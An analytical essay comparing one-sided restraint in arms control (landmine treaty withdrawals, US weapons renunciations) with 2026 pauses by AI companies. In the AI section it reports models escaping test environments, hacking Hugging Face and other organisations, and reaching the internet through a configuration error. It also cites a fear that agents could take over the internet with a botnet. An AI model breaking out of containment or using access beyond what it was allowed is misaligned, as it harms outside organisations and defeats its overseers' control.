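Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Human Rights Watch has identified at least 13 types of Russian anti-personnel mine there, including some scattered by rockets. Almost a quarter of Ukraine may be contaminated with mines and unexploded munitions, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Russian minefields also slowed Ukraine's attempt to break through in the south in 2023. Ukraine's new Western armoured vehicles got stuck in deep belts of mines under artillery fire, and its soldiers had to clear paths by hand.

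In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the convention. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown sharply and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave, and its parliament approved withdrawal in June by 157 votes to 18.

A withdrawal takes effect six months after the United Nations receives notice of it. The five countries gave notice on three different dates.

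| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine belongs to the convention too, but a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. Its foreign ministry argued that Ukraine had joined before any Russian aggression and that the treaty now limited its right to defend itself (Dzheripa, 2026, *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines*). In July 2025 Ukraine said it was suspending the convention for the rest of the war. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

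Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the landmine treaty. Sharing a border with Russia was therefore not enough by itself to make a government leave, though Norway's short border makes staying easier.

The countries that left the Ottawa Convention have begun to rearm. Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros to buy and produce munitions, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*. Newdick (2026) reported in October, in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, that Finland is moving to restart production at home. It plans to make about as many mines as it destroyed a decade earlier. Fakti's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* reports that President Alexander Stubb has promised to keep the mines in storage in peacetime.

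### The military case and the humanitarian objections

The military case for landmines is mostly that they would slow an invasion. The Baltic states are small and have few troops, so a Russian attack could overrun much of their territory before NATO reinforcements arrived. Minefields would also push the attackers onto routes that the defenders' guns already covered. Anti-personnel mines protect anti-tank mines, because enemy engineers who come on foot to remove the larger mines risk stepping on the smaller ones. In Ukraine, Russian infantry has often attacked in small groups on foot or on motorcycles, which anti-tank mines do little to stop.

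Opponents question how much of this depends on the banned type of mine. A 1996 study of 26 wars by the International Committee of the Red Cross found that anti-personnel mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome. The Russian defences of 2023 combined them with anti-tank mines, trenches, artillery, helicopters and drones, and nobody has separated the contribution of each. The war in Ukraine is good evidence that thick minefields slow an army down, but much weaker evidence that Finland needs anti-personnel mines as well as the anti-tank mines it was always free to keep.

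The humanitarian objection to landmines is that they harm civilians. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, recorded at least 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover munitions in 2025, which Global Rift reports was the worst year since 2020. In past years most of the victims were civilians, and many were children. Anyone can set off a mine, and it remains dangerous long after a war ends. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) sets out the objection of Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, that the plan would endanger civilians and erode the protections the treaty had built up.

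Russia's ambassador to Finland, Pavel Kuznetsov, made a similar point. According to Sputnik's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), a Russian state media report, he said that Moscow was indifferent to the withdrawal and that Finnish civilians would be most at risk, because any mined land would be Finland's own. He had an interest in playing down the effect on Russia, but he was right about where the mines would lie. Finland can reduce the danger by storing mines in depots and recording where it lays them, though accurate records are hard to keep once the fighting moves.

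Campaigners also worry that when countries leave the treaty because they feel threatened, others will conclude that its promise never to use these mines under any circumstances was only for peacetime. Lithuania had already left the separate ban on cluster munitions in March 2025. Governments on the border reply that they cannot be expected to accept a greater risk of occupation for the sake of an example that Russia has ignored for more than 25 years. Finland is storing mines and not laying them, so the harm to civilians depends on whether war comes, but its withdrawal has already damaged the treaty.

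### Comparing the two cases

Russia did not change its behaviour in response to either pledge. It refused to join the anti-satellite missile pledge and kept developing other weapons, including the alleged nuclear satellite. It also kept its landmines while its neighbours destroyed theirs, and later used them in huge numbers in Ukraine.

The nuclear satellite could do far more damage than a landmine, yet it gives the United States little reason to resume missile tests. Blowing up another old American satellite would not stop Russia from launching Sputnik-S or protect anything from its radiation. Russia could do that damage whether or not the United States tested missiles, so it does not count towards L in the test set out earlier. The United States can respond with better-protected satellites, replacements and its own weapons in orbit, all of which the pledge allows.

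Finnish mines would slow a Russian invasion, but they would not protect Finnish soldiers from Russian mines. The harm that counts towards L is therefore the extra ground and lives Finland would lose without mines of its own. Russia's conduct in Ukraine made that harm look larger, since it showed that Moscow would invade a neighbour and that minefields could still hold up a modern army. It also made the offset Finland had bought, directional charges and drones, look smaller, because these weapons need operators, whose numbers fall in a long war.

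The United States has kept its satellite pledge, while Finland, Poland, Lithuania and Estonia have abandoned the mine ban, even though the ban was the stronger commitment. The ban was a ratified treaty that required six months' notice to leave, whereas the pledge was made in a speech. But the pledge is less than five years old, while the mine ban held for about 13 years in Finland and Poland and for more than 20 in Lithuania and Estonia. The United States has also not yet fought a war in which it badly needed to destroy satellites.

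A launch of Sputnik-S would put more pressure on the American pledge. Cosmos 2553 circles about 2,000 kilometres up, and a missile would need a range of about 4,000 kilometres to reach that height, by the Federation of American Scientists' rule of thumb. A president might want a test to prove that an American missile could do so. But a destructive test at that height would leave debris for centuries, and in a war the United States could fire at the Russian satellite without breaking the pledge, which covers only tests.

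## What made restraint last or fail in these cases

The history so far includes nine acts of restraint, if we count Bush's withdrawals of nuclear artillery and sea-launched cruise missiles separately and include Gorbachev's 1985 test halt. In late 2026, four were still in force and four had ended. The ninth, the withdrawal of nuclear cruise missiles from American ships and submarines, will end if the Navy meets Congress's deadlines.

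| Restraint | What the rival did | What the restrained side had instead | How it could check on the rival | How long it lasted, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | In kind: the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | Nuclear weapons, defensive research | Intelligence only, until a defector supplied proof in 1989 | Still in force |
| US production of chemical weapons, 1969 | In kind: the Soviet Union kept producing | Existing chemical stocks, nuclear weapons | Poorly | 18 years; the Pentagon persuaded Congress that the old stock was inadequate |
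| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | In kind: the United States kept testing | Existing warheads | Well, with seismic sensors | 18 months; the United States would not join |
| US nuclear artillery, 1991 | Reciprocated, probably incompletely | Accurate conventional weapons | No inspections | Still in force |
| US nuclear cruise missiles at sea, 1991 | Reciprocated at sea, but kept many other tactical weapons | Nuclear bombs, air-launched missiles, later a low-yield submarine warhead | No inspections | A successor is due from 2032, mainly to answer a limited Russian strike |
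| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Moscow had already stopped; China went on until 1996 | Data from 1,030 tests, research without explosions | Seismic sensors, which can miss very small tests | Still in force |
| A large Chinese nuclear arsenal, from 1964 | Substituted: the United States built missile defences and precision weapons | From the 1990s, cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and conventional missiles | Easily; much of the American programme was public | Until about 2020; experts disagree about why |
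| US destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, 2022 | Substituted: Russia and China refused the pledge and developed other space weapons | Missile-defence interceptors, weapons in orbit | Easily, because such tests leave debris | Apparently still in force |
| Landmines in Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, 2003–2012 | In kind: Russia kept its mines and laid them in Ukraine | Anti-tank mines, directional charges, drones | Easily, once Russia used them | 13 to 22 years; Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

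Whether a restraint is still in force is a crude measure of its success, because China's restraint lasted more than fifty years before it ended, while the American anti-satellite pledge is only four years old.

### Why the cases make restraint look safer than it is

Nine cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. The United States is a party to eight of them, and two began with the same speech.

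The way cases are selected also affects what can be concluded from them. Historians know most about restraints that a leader announced. A government that considers giving up a weapon and decides that doing so is too dangerous leaves no restraint to study. Governments also tend to give up the weapons they value least. Suppose a government ranks ten weapons by usefulness, gives up the bottom two and never wants them back. Anyone who studied only those two would conclude that restraint always holds, without knowing whether it would hold for the other eight.

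One side's restraint can also last without restraining its rival. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington typically keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The US renunciation of biological weapons supports the complaint, since it lasted through nearly two decades in which the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program. It is harder to tell whether the anti-satellite pledge restrained Russia, which may have had its own reasons for not destroying another satellite.

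### Weapons that a state could do without

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts to limit weapons from antiquity onwards and explains their results by how desirable and feasible the limits were. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against the needless suffering, harm to civilians and danger to political stability it causes. Feasibility is higher when states can agree on a clear limit, comply with it and check whether others comply, and when fewer states have to take part. Limits have the best chance of success when both are high.

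In Scharre and Lamberth's account, military value matters most, so many of the successes involve weapons that are not very effective. But they argue that states also give up some useful weapons. Most states have stopped using poison gas despite its military value, because they fear retaliation and dislike the suffering it causes.

The weapon's low value when restraint began explains several of the nine cases. The Joint Chiefs thought little of biological weapons, nuclear shells were nearly obsolete, and the United States had not destroyed a satellite with a missile for fourteen years when it promised to stop doing so. China is an exception, because it kept few nuclear warheads for half a century even though they are about the most valuable weapons a state can own. A weapon's value can also rise after a state has given it up. Scowcroft wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships in 1991, and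 most European governments saw little need for landmines in 2003, but their successors disagreed.

A strong offset, s, is a different condition, because a useful weapon may still be easy to replace. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth build on, finds that states resist banning a weapon when it is the only way they can achieve some goal. The offset fits the outcomes well, but partly because it is hard to measure, so anyone who knows that a restraint collapsed can decide afterwards that the offset must have been too low.

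Judgments of how well another capability made up for the one given up are better evidence when they were made without knowing whether the restraint would last. For example, the yearly certifications of American warheads are a good reason to think that other capabilities make up well for nuclear testing. Two cases don't fit the pattern of restraint lasting when the substitute is strong. In 1969 Defense Secretary Laird's office thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient answer to an all-out chemical attack, yet the United States later resumed making chemical weapons. The renunciation of biological weapons lasted even though nuclear weapons were a weak answer to a secret release of disease.

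When a weapon endangers its owner, that danger can give the owner a reason for restraint. Scharre and Lamberth recount that in the First World War Germany withdrew a bayonet with a serrated edge for sawing wood, after reports that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing men they caught with one. Germany needed no promise from the enemy, because the withdrawal protected its own soldiers. Anti-satellite tests are similar, since the debris threatens the tester's own satellites. But landmines mostly endanger the civilians of the country that lays them, and Finland is preparing to make them again. In the chemical case, the danger helped to end the restraint, because the Pentagon could offer binary munitions as a safer replacement for old ones that leaked.

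### Whether the old weapon would answer the rival's move

Restraint tended to last when the restrained side could not have countered its rival's move by resuming what it had given up. This was true of American biological weapons, destructive anti-satellite tests and explosive nuclear tests. Of the conditions considered here, this one has the fewest exceptions.

In the cases where restraint ended, the weapon that a country had limited or given up could address the threat it faced. Finnish mines would slow a Russian invasion, more Chinese warheads would restore a threatened ability to retaliate, and American chemical weapons would hamper Soviet troops in return. When the United States kept testing new warhead designs after 1985, the Soviet Union needed tests of its own to keep up. Whether the cruise missile fits this pattern is disputed, because its critics say the United States can already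 answer a limited Russian strike with other weapons.

This condition predicts timing poorly, as the long delay before China's build-up shows. Leaders may also respond with the wrong weapon, as Trump did when he ordered nuclear tests in response to Russian tests of delivery systems. The condition comes from these same nine cases, so most of them would be expected to fit it. A fair test would need other cases.

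### Resumption, law and domestic support

How easily a state can reverse a restraint seems to have less effect on whether the restraint ends than on how much danger the state faces when it does. A government might be calmer about keeping a restraint it could quickly reverse. Kissinger's staff were reassured that the United States could soon make biological agents again, and American interceptors could attack satellites at short notice. But the Soviet Union could also resume nuclear tests quickly, and did so in 1987. Finland left the mine treaty even though it had to restart production. Slow resumption has at least kept the nuclear cruise missile out of service for longer, since Congress has funded it for years without getting one to sea.

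Reciprocation helped in some cases. The Soviet reply in 1991 removed much of the reason to bring back nuclear artillery, and mutual agreement stopped American chemical production after the one-sided halt had failed. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep to their agreements much more from fear of reprisal than from fear of legal consequences. Their best examples are from wartime, such as Hitler's early reluctance to bomb British cities. The biological case does not fit, because the United States stayed within a treaty it believed the Soviet Union was breaking.

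Scharre and Lamberth also find that legal status has little or no bearing on success, and the nine cases mostly support this. Nuclear artillery has been gone for 35 years on the basis of a televised announcement, while five countries have left the mine treaty after ratifying it. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth listed that treaty among the clear and complete bans that had largely worked, so having a clear ban did not prevent the withdrawals either. Law mattered more for the renunciation of biological weapons, because a treaty made it harder to reverse.

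In democracies, domestic institutions can keep a country in a treaty after an opponent has violated it, an effect that Lamberth and Scharre call "stickiness" in their later article. Institutions can also work against restraint. The US Congress forced a test halt on Bush and held up chemical weapons for years, but it also saved the cruise missile that Biden tried to cancel. Finland's parliament voted by a large majority to leave the mine treaty. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), changes of leader or social unrest create uncertainty that can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise and the attempt to overthrow him both preceded important acts of restraint. Domestic politics seems to determine when restraint starts or stops more often than it determines whether a country can tolerate it.

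### The price of letting a rival look

A state that holds back alone usually has no right to inspect its rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why such rights are hard to obtain even in a negotiated deal. Inspectors who check for cheating also see things that would help their own state win a war. Without that risk, fear of secret cheating should not be an obstacle, because a government that wants to prove its honesty could admit inspectors.

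In their model one state could arm in secret and another watches it. With some of the letters changed, the watched state will keep to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects work that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for compliance that the cheater stands to lose, G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the work. The discount factor δ makes later payoffs count slightly less than present ones.

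Suppose R is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If a round of work succeeds one time in ten, the watcher has to detect at least a third of such efforts to deter cheating. If it succeeds one time in five, the watcher has to detect seven in eight. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

Inspections raise openness (τ). But beyond some level of openness, the watcher learns so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of openness is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe.

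No such level existed in Iraq after 1991. The office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him. He obstructed the inspectors even after the programmes had stopped, and the US government took this as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but not armies or aircraft. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want France to discover how low its military stocks were.

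The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets can change. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the details of others.

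Coe and Vaynman studied failed negotiations as well as successful ones, so their evidence is less lopsided than a list of restraints that governments adopted. But their theory assumes that both governments would gain from a deal and are ready to bargain. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be seriously open to an agreement before monitoring becomes the problem.

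Being able to see what a rival was doing did not make one-sided restraint last in the nine cases, although the theory suggests that a government holding back alone can rely only on what its own satellites, sensors and spies can see. The US renunciation of biological weapons survived even though Washington had one of the poorest views of its rival's activity. Finland could see exactly what Russia was doing with mines and left the mine treaty because of it. Checking matters most when a government means to hold back only as long as its rival does, whereas Nixon had decided that the United States could do without biological weapons whatever Moscow did.

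### Signals that cost something

A government can also judge a rival's intentions from what the rival is willing to risk. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd shows that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes illustrate Kydd's model with numbers and test it on human subjects in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020).

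Two governments each choose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds. In the second round, a benign government gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, while a hostile government gets these payoffs in reverse. Either type loses 1 if it alone cooperates and gets nothing if neither does. The first-round payoffs are the same, multiplied by a factor α.

Suppose each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. A hostile government that cooperates in the first round loses α on average compared with refusing, because it passes up a chance to exploit the other side. A benign government loses only α/3. If cooperating convinces a benign partner, either type can expect to gain about 0.67 in the second round. A hostile government therefore has reason to fake good intentions when α is below 0.67, while a benign one has reason to risk cooperating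 when α is below 2. When α is between 0.67 and 2, only benign governments cooperate in the first round, so cooperating is a convincing sign of good intentions.

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, for small cash payments. Costlier gestures were more reliable signs of benign intent. Benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative gestures when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. But when players started with only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, pairs of benign players still fell into conflict 60–80% of the time, even at medium stakes. The signal was much weaker than Kydd's model predicts.

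Students playing for a dollar are an imperfect guide to governments, which have advisers and much more to lose. The game also leaves out substitution. A hostile rival that has already replaced a weapon loses almost nothing by giving up the old one, so doing so isn't evidence of peaceful intentions.

The United States gave up so little militarily when Nixon renounced biological weapons that a hostile American government might have done the same. This fits Alibek's account that he and his colleagues did not believe the renunciation. *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, argues that the other side believes such signals when the leaders who send them show that they are politically vulnerable at home. If this is right, a step that requires little military sacrifice could still convince a rival by putting the leader's career at risk.

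On Kydd's account, though, the restraint that is easiest for a country to keep gives a rival little reason to believe in its good intentions, because the country gives up little by it.

### The test applied to American nuclear tests and China's arsenal

For the American test halt, B was modest. It includes the money saved and the avoidance of protest and possible contamination, but excludes the benefit that specialists stress most, which is that other countries hold back too. This modest benefit was enough to sustain restraint because L was small, with China so far behind in test experience, and research kept the offset, s, high. If the United States came to need a new type of warhead that its old test data did not cover, s would fall. Proof that China was learning a great deal from secret tests would raise L.

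China's restraint began with a large B, because China was poor and badly needed the money it saved. As the economy grew, the savings mattered less. Meanwhile, American interceptors and precision weapons raised L, and China's cyberweapons and conventional missiles offset much less of this harm than of the harm from the American conventional advantage around Taiwan. The changes in B, s and L all favoured a bigger arsenal, but they were too gradual to explain why construction began in 2020. If Zhao is right that Xi wanted to make Washington treat China more carefully, L also included a political harm, though nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how large Xi thought it was.

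## AI companies that paused in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI companies, each stopped some of their work on new models. The pauses were small tests of one-sided restraint. Most lasted days or weeks, and nearly all followed safety failures at the company that paused. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a standing promise to pause because it did not trust its competitors to hold back too.

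### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks since 2023. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the older versions set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. In 2024 it described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

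Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge on 24 February. Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It provisionally defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

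The first promise is what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, and the second resembles conditional reciprocity. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt it most.

Anthropic justified dropping its pledge to pause by arguing that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind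 had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because competitors would build some unsafe models whether or not Anthropic paused. Only the extra harm from a pause counts towards L. That includes lost safety research and customers who move to a less careful company, and it could still be large.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defends the change, pointing out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the rewrite abandons many earlier commitments and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. The old pledge had an escape clause, but Anthropic used it before any competitor had taken advantage of a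 pause.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

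On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

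OpenAI paused only part of its work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

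OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It then had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet connection.

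OpenAI patched the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By December it had therefore been training frontier models again for two months, though without live internet access.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

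### Whether competitors slowed down

Competitors kept releasing models. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, six days before OpenAI announced its first training pause (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). During the September pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

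These releases are weak evidence about how competitors responded, because companies train a model well before they release it. A company could also slow its training without telling anyone. Still, there is no public sign that any competitor paused because OpenAI had. Anthropic paused around the time of OpenAI's first pause, but it too did so after break-ins by its own models.

Competitors would also have found the September pause hard to match. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. During those three weeks, a company relying on public statements could have held back in response to a pause that had already ended. The pause did not meet Schelling's condition that an unspoken bargain be clear to both sides.

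OpenAI was probably not trying to start such a bargain. It told reporters that the August measures were part of a general tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But in its own announcement, OpenAI gave the attack as one of two main reasons for the measures, and the September pause was a direct response to another escape. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has good reason to stop and repair its systems whatever its competitors do. In the earlier test, B was large, and L was small because competitors could gain little in two weeks.

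OpenAI sacrificed more by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had to postpone a product. But companies often delay products that fail their tests, so even this delay is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would give up an advantage for the common good.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. If OpenAI applied this rule to itself, it could slow every such run at the company, including those with no known fault. OpenAI described the strictest version, a full evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, as something to work towards.

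### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI development would benefit everyone. He writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

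Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk. He is asking for a slower pace, not a pause. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees.

He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

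Anthropic made a one-sided commitment to the first step. This was not restraint in the sense used here, because the presence of evaluators does not by itself slow development. It could, however, make a later promise to slow down easier to believe.

According to Bauschard's summary in *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slowed further, China could move ahead, which Amodei says "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In terms of the earlier test, he expects L to stay tolerable until the lead runs out and then become enormous.

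Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what counts as a lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories and weapons. This is a good objection because L depends on what a rival can do with its AI rather than where it ranks.

He also accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This criticism is less fair, because Amodei says Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control.

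### Who matched what, and the charge of self-interest

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but offered no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that companies did not need to slow down together and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

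Chinese state media dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold China back, and President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His refusal was a serious setback for the second step, which needs government help. The evaluators did better, as similar steps were advocated in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and six technology companies signed this voluntary agreement later that month.

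Some critics saw self-interest in the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers saw the essay as marketing for the share sale, though he chose to take it at face value.

A leading company could benefit if everyone slowed down and its competitors stayed behind. But Anthropic makes money by selling more capable models, so a real slowdown would also cost it revenue. Its commitment on evaluators does not settle what its motives are. Kydd argues that observers can learn little about intentions from a gesture that requires little sacrifice, and Anthropic did not have to delay any model to make this commitment.

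Karpf mainly asks whether anyone should let the industry police itself. Amodei has moved somewhat closer to Karpf's view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. The fifth part of the law would pace frontier AI more generally.

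Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply on 2 December, thezvi asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included every relevant country. The answer matters because verification could help a government or company that would stop if its rivals did, but would not persuade one that wants to continue anyway.

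By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman found that the need to protect secrets also limits arms inspections.

### How far companies resemble states

The pauses show that a company can quickly stop its most advanced training, keep selling its existing products and resume training within weeks. A government could order the same thing. But OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. Neither pause was long enough to test how a company would respond if a competitor overtook it, let alone how a government would.

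Congress could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI with one law, so that none of them had to hold back alone, but no authority can do that to the United States and China. The stakes also differ, because a company that falls behind may lose customers and investors, while a government may fear losing a war. A government also has armed forces and other means that could offset part of a rival's gain.

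Anthropic's policy rewrite may be better evidence about a long national pause than the short stoppages are. Anthropic gave up its pledge because it expected competitors to take advantage of it, whereas Finland gave up its landmine ban after Russia had invaded a neighbour. A government could likewise end a pause before its rival had gained anything. This might be harder if the government had written the pause into law, since Anthropic could change its policy with its board's approval.

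## How long the United States could slow down alone before China caught up

An American law that slowed AI development would not bind Chinese companies. By the usual measure, American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped development completely, China would probably need longer than that to catch up, because part of its progress comes from copying American work and there would soon be less to copy. The most detailed model of this catch-up gives an estimate of 12 months. That estimate is based on judgment, and other rough evidence is consistent with anything from about 6 to 13 months.

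### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It combines many test results into one score per model. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and calculates how much time has passed since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

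This figure is the raw lead, the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. A government planning to halt needs to know the catch-up time, the number of months the follower would take to reach the point where the leader stopped.

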